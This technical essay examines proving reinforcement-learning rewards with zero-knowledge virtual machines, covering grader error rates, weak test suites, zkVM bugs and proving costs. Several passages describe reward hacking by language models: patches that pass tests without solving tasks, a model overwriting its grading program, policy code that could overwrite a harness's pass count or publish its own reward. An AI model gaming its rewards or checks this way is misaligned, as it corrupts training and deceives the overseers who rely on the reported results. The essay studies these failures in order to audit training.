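Replacing a time limit with an instruction limit also changes which programs pass. Suppose a processor ticks 3 billion times a second, and the trainer replaces a five-second limit with a limit of 15 billion instructions, the number the processor would execute in five seconds at one per tick. A program that often waits for data from memory might execute one instruction every two ticks. If it needs 10 billion instructions, it takes 6.7 seconds, so it passes only under the instruction limit. A tight arithmetic loop might execute three instructions per tick. If it needs 30 billion, it finishes in 3.3 seconds but exceeds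 the instruction limit.

The policy would then learn to write programs with few instructions, which are not always the fastest ones. This should matter little for most tasks, since the limit is only there to stop endless loops and very slow methods, but it matters more when the task is to make code faster. As with a fixed-point reward model, the trainer has to test the new limit on known correct solutions first and then use it during training. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes newly generated tests that caught a wrong program, but their inputs were so slow to process that most correct programs failed too.

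### How often math graders are wrong

When math graders make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers. Xin tested this on four graders, without human labels, by rewriting 4,990 reference answers. Some rewrites could not change an answer's meaning, such as adding a full stop, while others did change it, such as adding 1 to a number. The graders gave 307,420 verdicts in total.

The four math graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of equivalent answers. Two of them were configurations of Math-Verify, which accepted 53.8% and 79.9% and disagreed on half of the pairs. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in the better configuration. Real responses contain these variations less often, so these percentages are not error rates for a training run, but they show how much a reward can depend on a setting that few developers report.

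One of the four graders also accepted wrong answers. It treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when the reference was smaller. The same grader returned no result for 12.7% of the equivalent answers because it could not parse them.

Studies of real responses have found the same tendency to reject correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared two graders on one model's answers to 500 math problems. The rule-based grader accepted no wrong answers but rejected 52 correct ones. For example, it rejected 0.028672 because the reference was written as the equal fraction 448/15625. The other grader, a language model, rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones.

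According to Gupta and Joshi, *TinyV* (2025) found that 38.5% of about 226,000 responses rejected by a rule-based grader were correct. *TinyV* used language models to find these errors, so the figure depends on how accurately those models judged the responses. The grader most often rejected correct responses because of differences in language, formatting and notation.

The error rate can also change during training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based graders rejected more correct answers as the models producing them became stronger. An auditor who measured a grader's errors only on responses from early in training could therefore underestimate its later error rate.

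### How often test suites are wrong

Test suites accept wrong programs when they check too few cases, and reject correct ones when they check details that the task didn't specify.

Rajan measured wrong acceptances on 49 repository tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A language model wrote patches intended to pass the tests without solving the task, and Rajan ran each patch that passed alongside the reference fix to compare their behavior. The tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix for 22.4% of the tasks when Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches, and for 57.8% when the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did.

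Different behaviour isn't always wrong, because a task may not specify the behaviour for every input. The rates were 8.2% and 21.8% when only differences on inputs that the task described were counted. The 49 tasks came from two projects and were not a random sample, so the rates may not hold for other code.

Tests also often reject correct solutions. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from the same benchmark, in which at least 59.4% had this problem. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, an automated audit flagged 387 of the 731 tasks in the previous version, and engineers then revised the flagged tasks. After these and further repairs, Rajan still found wrong patches that passed the tests in 23 of 100 sampled tasks, with only one attempt at each.

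Careful design can reduce errors. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports that people checked 200 of its grader's verdicts and found two wrong acceptances and two wrong rejections. The researchers had built half of these cases to be valid and half invalid, so responses from a policy trained against the grader would be a harder test.

### Do models learn to exploit weak tests?

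Zhang trained a small coding model in two groups of runs. One group used about three tests per task, and the other used about 100 different tests for the same tasks. Everything else was identical, including the random seeds. The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. Zhang inspected all 2,821 wrongly rewarded programs in the first group and found that about half contained real bugs.

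But the share of these programs in the policy's output stayed flat during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong answers. On new tasks, the two groups' pass rates differed by only 0.20 percentage points. Zhang's main experiment trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for 400 steps, so the result may not hold for larger models or longer runs.

Other experiments found more harm. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that when problems with weak tests were mixed into the training data, the policy stopped improving early or collapsed. The paper suggests that the policy may have learned to ignore unusual cases or to write brute-force programs. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) compared the original and strengthened tests for the same 4,889 repository tasks. By step 250, the policy had mastered 40.9% of the tasks under the original tests but 29.0% under the strengthened ones,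 which suggests that some of the successes under the original tests were false.

Gupta and Joshi argue that the number of errors matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger them. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one experiment they cite, researchers planted a fault that rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the fault. In another, a model that could overwrite its grading program did so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

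Wrong solutions can also enter training data without any planted fault. Rajan examined 873 patches, all of which had passed their tests, from a dataset used to fine-tune a coding model. A language model judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes, though no person checked these labels. One patch had a special rule to skip the exact location that the test checked in a nested data structure.

There is therefore strong evidence that policies exploit a simple trick that works every time. The evidence is weaker for ordinary gaps in a test suite, where each wrong program may pass the tests for only one task.

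### A valid proof of a wrong reward

A proof shows what value the declared checker returned, even if the checker was wrong. A trainer using the faulty grader in Xin's audit could prove a reward of 1 for a response of 10,001 when the reference answer is 10,000. If a runner reads only the exit status, the trainer could also prove the reward for a candidate that calls `sys.exit(0)`. Both proofs would be correct, because the policy trained on these rewards.

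The commitment still makes these errors easier to find if the auditor can run the checker. Xin's audit needed only ordinary processors and no access to a policy. Rajan's checks on SWE-bench cost $14.36 in language-model fees. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task before training and used them to predict which test suites would reward wrong code. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false rewards that later appeared (1 would be a perfect match).

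An auditor who finds a fault after training can also trace its effects. For the faulty grader, the auditor could search the committed data for reference answers of at least 10,000, rerun those checks with a stricter tolerance, and count how many rewards change. Without a commitment, the trainer could claim it had used a corrected grader all along.

The trainer may want to keep the tests secret so that they don't end up in another model's training data. It can show them to the auditor in confidence. If the auditor isn't allowed to see them, it could submit its own programs and ask for a proof of each result, though this would reveal only the faults those programs trigger.

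Trainers also must be able to repair a checker during a run. Each new version needs its own commitment before the first step that uses it, and the auditor must retest it because repairs can introduce new errors. In Rajan's experiments, 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to fix weak test suites rejected the reference solution.

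## Can a zero-knowledge virtual machine run these checkers?

A zkVM suits a math grader like NVIDIA's, because the grader only applies fixed rules to text. Running code that the policy wrote is harder, because the zkVM has to run Python without an operating system and stop the policy's program from changing its own reward. Whole-repository tasks rely on containers, build tools and many separate processes, which current zkVMs don't provide.

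### From grader to trace

Most zkVMs prove programs written for RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. The developer writes the guest program in an ordinary language, usually Rust, and a compiler turns it into RISC-V instructions. RISC Zero, OpenVM, Pico, Jolt and Succinct's SP1 all work this way.

Suppose a guest program is grading the earlier question about the sum of all primes below 20 and has found the text "77" after "Answer:". It then has to convert the text into a number and compare that number with the reference answer. Computers store the character "7" as 55, so subtracting 48 gives the digit 7.

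The zkVM's executor runs the instructions one at a time and records each of them in a table called the execution trace. Without the instructions that control the loop, the trace looks like this:

| Step | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load the character at address 5,000 | 55 |
| 2 | Subtract 48 | 7 |
| 3 | Multiply the total, 0, by 10 | 0 |
| 4 | Add the digit | 7 |
| 5 | Load the character at address 5,001 | 55 |
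| 6 | Subtract 48 | 7 |
| 7 | Multiply the total by 10 | 70 |
| 8 | Add the digit | 77 |
| 9 | Subtract the reference answer, 77 | 0 |
| 10 | Set the reward to 1 if the last result is below 1, otherwise to 0 | 1 |

### Proving the trace

The trainer could write anything in this table, so the proof has to show that every row is right. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) explains how zkVMs do this with equations over a finite field. The main difficulty is that arithmetic on a 32-bit processor wraps around at 2³², while arithmetic in the field wraps around at a prime.

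Step 9 shows how the equations handle this. For a result r = a − b, the trainer supplies an extra number c, which must be 0 or 1, and proves

r + b = a + 2³² · c

When the answer in the response is 77, r and c are both 0. When it is 76, the subtraction wraps around and r is 4,294,967,295. The equation then holds with c = 1, and step 10 gives a reward of 0. Neither value of c allows r to be 0 for this answer. The zkVM also splits r into four bytes and uses a lookup to check that each is between 0 and 255. If the field has fewer than 2³² elements, the zkVM applies the equation one byte at a time and carries from each byte to the next.

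Other equations check that each row carries out the instruction at the current position in the program and that jumps go to the positions the program specifies.

Memory needs a separate check, because the equations for step 1 don't check whether address 5,000 held 55. A common method records every access as an entry with an address, a value and a time. Each access removes the last entry for that address and adds a new one. When the guest read in the response, it added the entry (5,000; 55; time 0). Step 1 removes that entry and adds (5,000; 55; time 1). At the end, the entries added must match the entries removed plus those still in memory. If the trainer claims that step 1 loaded 54, which is the character "6", the trainer has to remove (5,000; 54; time 0), which was never added. The zkVM compares the two collections at a random point, much as the lookup argument does with its sums of fractions.

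Long runs produce traces too large to prove in one piece. RISC Zero's *Guest Optimization Guide* describes how its zkVM splits a run into segments. Between segments, the zkVM saves memory in 1-kilobyte pages under a Merkle root. The first time a segment uses a page, the guest must check it against that root, which takes between 1,094 and 5,130 cycles, while most instructions take one or two. A tiny grader that uses one page each for its code, its working data and the response would therefore spend over 7,000 cycles on loading pages and perhaps a few dozen on converting and comparing "77". Grading all eight responses of a group in one run would spread the page-loading cycles across them.

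The trainer can prove the segments at the same time on different machines, then join the proofs in pairs. Each join proves that both proofs are valid and that the second segment started from the state where the first ended. For eight segments, seven joins produce one proof for the whole run.

### What the auditor receives

The auditor receives the program's identity, its public output and the proof. The identity is a short value derived from the compiled program, called a verification key in SP1 and an image ID in RISC Zero. The auditor can check the proof without running the grader or seeing the trace.

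The public output has to contain more than the reward. A forum thread, *Succint proofs of risc-v transactions using a black-box riscv zkvm*, explains that such a proof shows that inputs exist for which this program produced this output. If the grader published only "1", the proof would show that some response could earn a 1, which is true of almost any grader. The guest must therefore hash the prompt, the response and the reference answer, each with its random number, and publish these commitments with the reward. It should also publish the training step and the response's place in its group, as a proof of a reward model's score would.

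In *SP1 and zkVMs*, a guide for security auditors, Baird stresses that everything outside the guest is part of the host, an ordinary program that a dishonest prover controls. The host can supply any input. If the host extracted the answer and passed only "77" to the guest, the trainer could pass "77" for a response whose answer was 76. The guest therefore has to extract the answer itself, from a response that matches the commitment.

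The identity depends on the compiled program, not on the source code that the auditor reads. So the auditor has to compile the source with the same compiler version and confirm that the result has the same identity.

### Precompiles and hints

Hashing a response would take many ordinary instructions, so zkVMs provide precompiles for it. RISC Zero's precompile for the hash function SHA-256 takes 68 cycles per 64-byte block, plus 6 to start. A response of 3,000 tokens contains perhaps 12,000 characters, or 188 blocks, so hashing it takes about 12,800 cycles, plus the cycles needed to load the memory pages that hold it.

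Succinct reports that a precompile cut the cycles needed to check 512 digital signatures from 6 billion to 50 million. *Measuring Per-Opcode Proving Time*, a comparison of SP1 and RISC Zero, found that RISC Zero proved SHA-256 operations about ten times faster than SP1 but took about 12 times as long for the hash function Keccak. It attributes the gaps to differences in precompiles, so a trainer should pick a hash function that its zkVM proves quickly. The precompiles in both systems are mainly for cryptography, so they make the commitments around a grader faster to prove but do little for reading text or running Python.

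Hints can reduce the computation in the grader itself. For example, the host could supply the position of the last "Answer:" in the response. The guest would have to check that "Answer:" appears there and doesn't appear again later. Without the second check, a trainer could choose whichever answer in the response it preferred.

Hints are less useful when a grader searches for something and fails. When Math-Verify uses SymPy to compare two expressions, the host could find algebraic steps that prove they are equal, and the guest could check those steps. But a list of steps can't show that SymPy's search would fail, so the guest would still have to run the search to prove a reward of 0. If the rule instead gave a reward of 0 whenever the trainer supplied no steps, the trainer could reject a right answer by withholding them.

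Lean has a similar problem. Converting the response into basic logical steps outside the guest and running only the kernel inside it would take the least computation. But the auditor would then know only that the theorem has a proof, not that the response contained one. A trainer could use the steps from a good response to reward a bad one. To prevent this, either the guest has to do the conversion too, or the policy has to write the logical steps directly.

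### What a guest program lacks

An ordinary program relies on an operating system to open files, start other programs and read the clock. A guest usually has none. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroOS*, built a library that supplies some of these functions for zkVMs, and their list of what it leaves out is a good guide to what a checker has to do without:

- Processes. The guest is a single program and cannot start another. Threads have to take turns, and they all share the same memory.
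- Signals, which operating systems use to interrupt a running program.
- A clock. A request for the time always returns zero.
- Random numbers. A request for one returns a fixed placeholder.
- Files and a network. The guest can print text, and the host has to supply everything else as input.

The virtual machine's lack of a clock and random numbers also protects the auditor, because a dishonest trainer could use either to influence the reward. Zou and colleagues suggest deriving both from public inputs, and the auditor could supply a seed as one of those inputs.

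Memory is also limited. In the version that RISC Zero's *zkVM Technical Specification* describes, a guest has 192 MB for its code and data. SP1's default memory allocator never reuses memory, and Succinct's *Advanced* documentation warns that some programs run out. An optional allocator reuses memory but uses more cycles.

A grader that applies text rules needs none of the missing functions. Numerical comparisons also work, although RISC Zero has no floating-point instructions and takes 60 to 140 cycles to emulate one basic floating-point operation. Unlike a graphics processor, it performs these operations in a fixed order, so the result is the same every time.

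A unit-test runner has to change much more. A guest can't run the candidate program in a second process and has no clock or signal to stop an endless loop, so something inside the guest has to count the candidate's steps. For repository tasks, the guest would also need build tools and a test framework that expect a full operating system.

### Running Python

Most math graders and many of the programs that policies write are in Python, which a zkVM cannot run directly. One solution is to compile a Python interpreter into the guest. eqtylab's *PyZero* does this with RustPython, an interpreter written in Rust, inside RISC Zero.

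PyZero runs every script in the same guest program, so the auditor can use the program's identity to confirm which interpreter ran, but not which grader. The guest must therefore also publish a commitment to the script. PyZero can also hide selected lines of a script from the person checking the proof, which is risky for a grader because a single hidden line could return 1 for every response.

PyZero shows that Python can run in a zkVM, but not that running it there is practical for grading. It depends on a pre-release toolchain from February 2024, and eqtylab publishes neither cycle counts nor a list of working libraries. Libraries with parts compiled for the standard Python interpreter, such as NumPy, generally don't work with RustPython. SymPy is written in Python, so it is more likely to work, but a trainer would have to test it along with the parser that Math-Verify uses.

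Loading a large library takes many instructions before any grading begins. A trainer might be able to avoid repeating that work, because RISC Zero's image ID identifies the whole memory from which a run starts. The trainer could start the interpreter once, load SymPy and declare the resulting memory as the guest program. The auditor could check that memory by repeating the loading on an ordinary computer.

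A smaller interpreter might take less computation. *monty* documents an experimental interpreter, Monty, designed to run Python written by language models. Monty is written in Rust, doesn't depend on C libraries and has no access to files or the network unless the host program provides it, all of which would make it easier to compile for a zkVM. The documentation does not mention zkVMs. Monty supports only part of Python and its standard library, so it is more likely to run a short function than to run SymPy.

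Monty would need at least one change. It stops a program after a set time, such as 20 milliseconds. Under ZeroOS the clock always reads zero, so that limit would never take effect, and a program containing `while True: pass` would run until the zkVM stopped it. Limiting the number of steps instead would solve this.

The trainer could also rewrite the checker in Rust. This is realistic for NVIDIA's short grader, and the Rust version would probably take far fewer cycles than running the same rules in an interpreter. The two versions might treat an unusual character or a repeated space differently, so the trainer would have to use the Rust version during training too.

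Rewriting the tests doesn't help with the candidate, which is still in Python. If the policy wrote Rust or C instead, the candidate would have to be compiled. Running a full compiler inside the guest would take a lot of memory and many cycles. If the candidate were compiled outside the guest, the trainer could swap in a different program, so the auditor would have to repeat the compilation.

### When the guest runs the model's code

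Developers normally use a zkVM to prove that code they wrote or chose ran correctly. But in a unit-test runner, the policy writes part of the code, and training rewards it for anything that makes the tests pass.

Suppose a candidate program in C runs directly in the guest and shares memory with the test harness, the code that runs the tests and computes the reward. The candidate can overwrite the harness's count of passed tests with a 3. It can also publish a reward of 1 and halt the guest before the harness compares anything. The proof would still be valid, because the zkVM executed every instruction correctly.

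A dispute over an earlier version of SP1 shows how much zkVM developers rely on the code not being malicious. RISC-V processors have a register, or storage slot, that always holds zero. SP1 kept its registers in the same address space as ordinary memory, so a program could overwrite the zero register. LambdaClass' *The future of ZK is in RISC-V zkVMs* describes a guest program that wrote a 1 to that register and then ran a correct test for prime numbers. The test reported that 42 is prime, and SP1's verifier accepted the proof.

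Succinct replied that this was not a security concern, because it assumes that guest programs are well-formed and not malicious. In *The question at hand*, the security firm Zellic largely agreed, because developers control the code they prove and run one program at a time, but it still recommended blocking such writes. Zellic's reasoning is reasonable for most users, but neither condition holds when a guest runs a policy's code next to the test harness.

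The simplest remedy is to run the candidate in an interpreter such as RustPython or Monty, where it is data and can do only what the interpreter allows. The harness should stay outside the interpreter and compare plain values, because if the tests ran inside, a candidate could still return an object that compares equal to everything. Monty's documentation shows this arrangement with a Rust program that runs a Fibonacci function in the interpreter and compares the result with 55.

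Another remedy is to prove the candidate's run separately. A second guest, containing the harness, then verifies that proof and compares the output with the expected answer. The candidate runs at full speed and cannot reach the harness's memory. But the proof doesn't establish which input the candidate received. Suppose a Fibonacci function is off by one and returns 34 for the input 10 and 55 for the input 11. A trainer could run it on 11, obtain a valid proof that it printed 55, and use that proof for the test on 10, where the correct answer is 55.

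To prevent this, trusted code has to read the committed test input, publish its fingerprint and block any further requests to the host. That code would share the candidate's memory, which brings back the original problem. One proposal in the forum thread is to rewrite the candidate's instructions so that every system call goes through trusted code, and to keep the trusted values in registers that the candidate may not use. This works only if the candidate can't change its own instructions. RISC Zero told the thread's participants that its zkVM couldn't set different permissions for different areas of memory. Verifying one proof inside another is also "extremely expensive", according to the thread.

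The third option is for the guest to run an emulator, a program that imitates a second RISC-V processor. The emulator stores the candidate's memory in an array, checks every address and counts every instruction. The candidate can overwrite anything in its own memory without reaching the harness, and it can be written in any language that compiles to RISC-V. But the guest has to run many instructions for each one of the candidate's. For one addition, the emulator has to fetch the instruction, split it into fields, choose the right routine, read two registers, add them, store the result and update the count. This takes roughly 35 cycles by RISC Zero's cycle counts. The forum thread suggests many thousands, but it gives no measurement and is about a complete blockchain client.

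| Remedy | Suitable for | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the candidate | Python and other interpreted languages | Many cycles per Python operation | A bug in the interpreter |
| Proving it separately | Compiled languages | Verifying one proof inside another | A run on the wrong input |
| Emulating a processor | Any language that compiles to RISC-V | Roughly 35 cycles per instruction | A bug in the emulator |

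Interpretation suits Python, because running a Python interpreter inside an emulator would multiply their overheads. Emulation makes more sense for compiled languages. It is easier to implement correctly than separate proofs, and a candidate that crashes just fails the test.

Newer zkVMs may offer protection that takes less computation. Succinct's *syscall_mprotect* documents a call in version 6 of SP1 that sets memory protection, and *sp1-core-executor*, part of SP1's source code, defines read, write and execute permissions for memory pages. A harness could make its own memory read-only before starting the candidate. The candidate must then be unable to use the same call to undo the protection, or to publish its own output. Ordinary processors prevent this by reserving such operations for the operating system.

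### Flaws in zkVMs

A zkVM is a large piece of software, and its bugs can undermine a proof even when the grader is correct. The most serious bugs make a zkVM accept a false trace. Wen and colleagues describe one in OpenVM. Some RISC-V instructions contain a small constant, which OpenVM split into two parts. The constant −1 is stored as 4,095, or 255 + 15 · 256. The second part should never exceed 15, but OpenVM didn't check this, so a dishonest prover could use 31 and turn the constant into 8,191. Step 2 of the grader also uses an instruction with a constant, so a similar bug could change the number the grader reads.

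Wen and colleagues built a tool that searches for such gaps by altering traces and checking whether the zkVM still accepts them. It found 14 previously unknown bugs in six leading zkVMs, all since fixed. When tested on 37 known bugs, it detected 25, so it probably missed some unknown ones too.

Other bugs prevent an honest trainer from producing a proof. In August 2026, zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* reported seven bugs found by running the same programs on several zkVMs and comparing the results. Three of them, one in SP1 and two in Pico, made valid programs impossible to prove. In the other four, the executor of SP1, OpenVM or Pico departed from the RISC-V standard. None of the seven led a verifier to accept a false result. zkSecurity also reproduced a more serious bug that *Arguzz* (2025) had found in an older version of RISC Zero. A dishonest prover could make memory reads return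 arbitrary values by using entries in the memory check that cancelled each other out.

Formal verification, which proves mathematically that software meets its specification, has reduced the risk that a virtual machine accepts an incorrect execution more than the risk that it cannot prove a correct one. zkSecurity reports that Succinct and the firm Nethermind verified that the core of SP1's newer design accepts only correct instructions. They did not verify that it can prove every correct instruction, and it later turned out to fail on one valid kind of jump.

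The compiler can also introduce errors, because a proof covers the compiled program, not its source code. *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) tested 88 known compiler bugs and found that 48 could make a guest on SP1 publish a wrong output. These bugs rarely affect programs that weren't written to trigger them. The researchers built 13 existing guests with faulty and corrected compilers, and the compiled programs were identical in 447 of 552 comparisons. In the other 105, the programs had the same code or gave the same results on every input tested.

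Deliberate use of these bugs is more worrying. Tan and colleagues asked a language model to write harmless-looking changes that would trigger a known compiler bug. The model succeeded in 11 of 20 projects, at a median cost of about $40 each. In four cases the guest published a wrong output, and in eight it failed on a valid input. The source code was correct each time, so a careful reviewer would have approved it.

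Tan and colleagues considered an outside contributor who has to get a change past the project's maintainers, whereas a dishonest trainer writes the grader and only has to get it past the auditor. The auditor can make this harder by choosing the compiler version, or by compiling the grader with a second compiler and comparing the rewards on a sample of responses.

If someone discovers a flaw in the virtual machine after training, the old proofs will still pass its faulty verifier but will no longer show that the rewards were right. The trainer should therefore keep the committed data so that the auditor can demand new proofs from a repaired version.

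### When an honest run cannot be proved

Training can't stop every time a proof fails, so the trainer and auditor need a rule for what happens to the reward. Many failures are avoidable. When a guest hits an error it doesn't handle, it halts without publishing the expected output. Baird recommends halting this way when the input is invalid. Halting is right when the response doesn't match its commitment, but a program that crashes or loops forever is a valid response with a bad answer, so the guest should catch the failure and publish a reward of 0.

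Some failures will remain. zkSecurity found a bug in SP1 and Pico, which correctly ran instructions whose result the processor should discard but couldn't prove them unless that result was zero. If a correct solution contained such an instruction and ran directly in the guest, it could pass every test and the trainer might still be unable to prove that it did. Interpreting or emulating the candidate reduces this risk, because the zkVM then executes only the interpreter's or emulator's own instructions.

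Each simple fallback rule creates an opportunity to cheat:

- If a missing proof means a reward of 0, a trainer can reject a right answer by claiming that its proof failed.
- If the trainer may report the reward without a proof, it can claim a failure whenever it wants to give a false reward.
- If the response is left out of the update, the trainer can choose what the policy learns. In the earlier group of eight, leaving out the two right responses would give the other six equal rewards, and the policy would learn nothing from the question.

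The policy can exploit the last rule too. In that group, a wrong answer counts as −0.25, while a response left out of the update counts as zero. If the policy found a way to make proofs fail, training would discourage wrong answers but not unprovable ones, so the policy could drift towards responses whose proofs fail.

A better rule requires the trainer to show that the failure is real. A zkVM bug will usually cause the same failure on the same input, so the auditor can check by running the declared version on the disputed response. If it fails, the auditor can run the checker on an ordinary computer and supply the reward itself. Failures that depend on the trainer's machine, such as running out of memory, shouldn't count, because the trainer can try again on a larger one.

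If the auditor isn't allowed to see the response, the trainer and auditor can at least agree before training on a limit to the share of rewards that go unproved. With a limit of one in 1,000, the trainer could still freely choose 1,000 rewards in a run of a million, and it could use all of them on the few prompts it cared about. The limit should therefore apply to each type of task as well as to the whole run.

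## Could proving keep up with the number of checks in a training run?

For checks that only compare text, it could. For symbolic mathematics and short unit tests, proving every reward would probably cost a noticeable share of the training budget, and perhaps several times the budget. For repository test suites, it would cost thousands of times too much. These answers come from one formula:

GPU-seconds = N · T · C / S

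Proving every test in a run would take N × T × C / S seconds of graphics processor (GPU) time, where N is the number of responses in the run, T is the number of tests per response, C is the number of cycles per test, and S is the number of cycles that one GPU can prove per second. For example, a million responses with ten tests each and 100 million cycles per test, proved at one million cycles per second, would take a billion GPU-seconds, or about 278,000 GPU-hours. Each input can vary a lot, so the estimate depends on finding realistic values.

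### How many rewards a run computes

DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero purely by reinforcement learning, with rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the run had 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question, for a total of 5.3 million responses. Training took about 198 hours on 512 H800 GPUs, or 101,000 GPU-hours, and DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000.

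Each response therefore took about 68 GPU-seconds of training, worth 3.8 cents. This figure is more useful than the total because a run with ten times as many responses needs ten times as many proofs and roughly ten times as much training. Runs in 2026 may be far larger than R1-Zero's. If their responses are also longer, each one costs more to train on, so more could be spent on its proof for the same percentage increase in cost.

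The kinds of question matter too. DeepSeek lists 26,000 prompts in mathematics, 17,000 in code, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. Almost half of these need little more than comparing an option or a number. (R1-Zero's step count implies about 208,000 different questions, so the mix in that run may have differed from this list.)

### How fast zkVMs prove

Most measurements of zkVM speed come from Ethereum, a blockchain that adds a new block of transactions every 12 seconds. Its developers want zkVMs to prove each block before the next one arrives.

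*Measuring Per-Opcode Proving Time* has the most useful independent figures. It tested SP1 on four RTX 4090 graphics processors. Proving a cycle took between 63 and 930 billionths of a second, depending on the operation, so each processor proved between 0.27 million and 4 million cycles per second. The slowest figure is for an elliptic-curve operation, where a precompile probably packs a lot of work into each cycle. The fastest is for a simple instruction that removes a value from a stack. SP1 runs this instruction through an interpreter for Ethereum's instruction set, which is similar to running a Python interpreter, so 4 million is a reasonable middle value for S.

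Developers' own figures are higher. ZKsync compared its zkVM, Airbender, with SP1 and RISC Zero on a program that computes Fibonacci numbers. BlockEden.xyz's *ZKsync Airbender zkVM* (2026) reports that, on one H100, Airbender ran at 21.8 million cycles per second, SP1 Turbo at 3.45 million and RISC Zero at 1.1 million. A Fibonacci loop is one of the easiest workloads, and joining the proofs takes extra time. Airbender takes 17 seconds to prove an Ethereum block without joining and about 35 seconds with it.

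*Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* (Sun, 2026) reports that a preview version of OpenVM proves an average block in 5.0 seconds on four RTX 5090s, or 20 GPU-seconds. The announcement gives no cycle count, but the Airbender figures allow a rough estimate. At 21.8 million cycles per second, Airbender's 17 seconds is about 370 million cycles. If OpenVM executes a similar number, it proves almost 20 million cycles per GPU-second. The blocks, instruction sets and precompiles all differ, so this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or more.

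The estimates below assume proving speeds of 1, 4 and 20 million cycles per GPU-second and a price of $0.42 for an hour on an RTX 5090. Ethproofs (2025), a site that tracks the performance of Ethereum provers, gives a typical range of $0.37 to $0.47. An hour on an H800 costs almost five times as much, at DeepSeek's price of $2, so comparing GPU-hours overstates the cost of proving relative to training.

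Speed also depends on how secure the proof is. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) argues for 128 bits of provable security and notes that many provers rely on unproven mathematical conjectures to reach their targets. OpenVM's preview offers 100 bits without relying on such conjectures, but Sun recommends against using it in production. An auditor with stricter requirements may have to accept slower proofs.

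### How many cycles a check takes

Judging by RISC Zero's published cycle counts, hashing a 3,000-token response and loading it into memory takes roughly 26,000 to 75,000 cycles, and comparing an integer answer adds little. A response of 32,768 tokens, R1-Zero's limit for most of its training, could take 800,000 cycles. Some rules also require checking every word. For R1, which it built after R1-Zero, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language, and computing it could take a similar number of cycles.

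The figures for Python graders and test suites are assumptions, based on ordinary running times at 3 billion instructions per second:

- Symbolic equality. In the low case, most answers match as text and SymPy rarely runs. In the middle case, SymPy takes 30 milliseconds, tripled because interpreters that fit in a zkVM are likely to be slower than standard Python. In the high case, a fifth of the answers reach a limit of 15 billion instructions.
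- Short unit tests. The low case has five tests of 10 million cycles, the middle case ten of 100 million, and the high case 50 of a billion. The high case is realistic for competition problems, since DeepSeek deliberately generated inputs large enough to make slow solutions exceed the time limit.
- Repository tests. The low case is ten seconds of processor time, with the code running directly in some future zkVM that supports it. The middle and high cases are one minute and ten minutes, with an emulator spending about 35 cycles on each instruction.

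| Cycles per response (T · C) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing an integer | 50,000 | 200,000 | 1 million |
| Symbolic equality | 10 million | 300 million | 3 billion |
| Short unit tests | 50 million | 1 billion | 50 billion |
| Repository test suite | 30 billion | 6 trillion | 60 trillion |

### What the proofs would cost

The next table shows the GPU-hours needed to prove 5.3 million rewards if every response used the same kind of check. The low case combines the fewest cycles with the fastest prover, and the high case combines the most cycles with the slowest. For comparison, training took 101,000 GPU-hours and cost $202,000.

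| Check | Low | Middle | High | Middle cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing an integer | 4 | 74 | 1,500 | $31 |
| Symbolic equality | 740 | 111,000 | 4.4 million | $47,000 |
| Short unit tests | 3,700 | 370,000 | 74 million | $155,000 |
| Repository test suite | 2.2 million | 2.2 billion | 89 billion | $930 million |

Proving integer comparisons would add at most 1.5% to the training run's GPU-hours. In the middle case, proving symbolic equality would take slightly more GPU-hours than the training itself but cost 23% as much, because the processors used for proving are cheaper. Proving short unit tests would take 3.7 times as many GPU-hours as training and cost 77% as much. If R1-Zero's responses followed DeepSeek's list of prompts, and every mathematics answer needed the symbolic check, the proofs would take about 115,000 GPU-hours and cost $48,000, or 24% of the training cost. Code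 makes up a fifth of the prompts but would account for more than two thirds of the proving total.

R1-Zero is a poor comparison for repository tasks. A model working on a repository may read files, run commands and try several fixes before it gets a reward, so each response takes much more training computation. Even if each response took 100 times as much, proving would still take about 220 times as many GPU-hours as training in the middle case.

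Learned rewards can be cheaper to prove than unit tests. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model has the same architecture as R1, which uses 37 billion weights per token, and takes only the final summary as input. At FlashProve's speed, proving a score for 1,000 tokens would take about 21 seconds on an H100 and cost around 1.2 cents, if an H100 costs as much as an H800. Proving ten short unit tests would take 250 seconds on a cheaper processor and cost 2.9 cents. A neural network does far more arithmetic, but specialised proof systems can exploit its regular structure, while a Python program has to go through a general-purpose zkVM one instruction at a time. DeepSeek used reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning. With 512 responses per step, they scored at most about 205,000 responses.

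The integer estimate assumes that the trainer proves many responses together, which matters because every proof has a fixed overhead. In Pi Squared's *Benchmarking of π² ZK Metamath checkers* (2025), SP1 took 0.69 seconds on four RTX 4090s to prove the smallest input and 0.74 seconds to prove one 160 times as large. Proving every integer comparison separately would therefore take at least 1,000 hours on that machine, or about 4,000 GPU-hours instead of 74. Putting all 512 responses of a training step in one proof would almost eliminate this overhead.

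### Proving after the step

The trainer can use each reward immediately and prove it later, as with reward-model scores. DeepSeek's software already computes rule-based rewards while graphics processors sample other responses or run the reward models.

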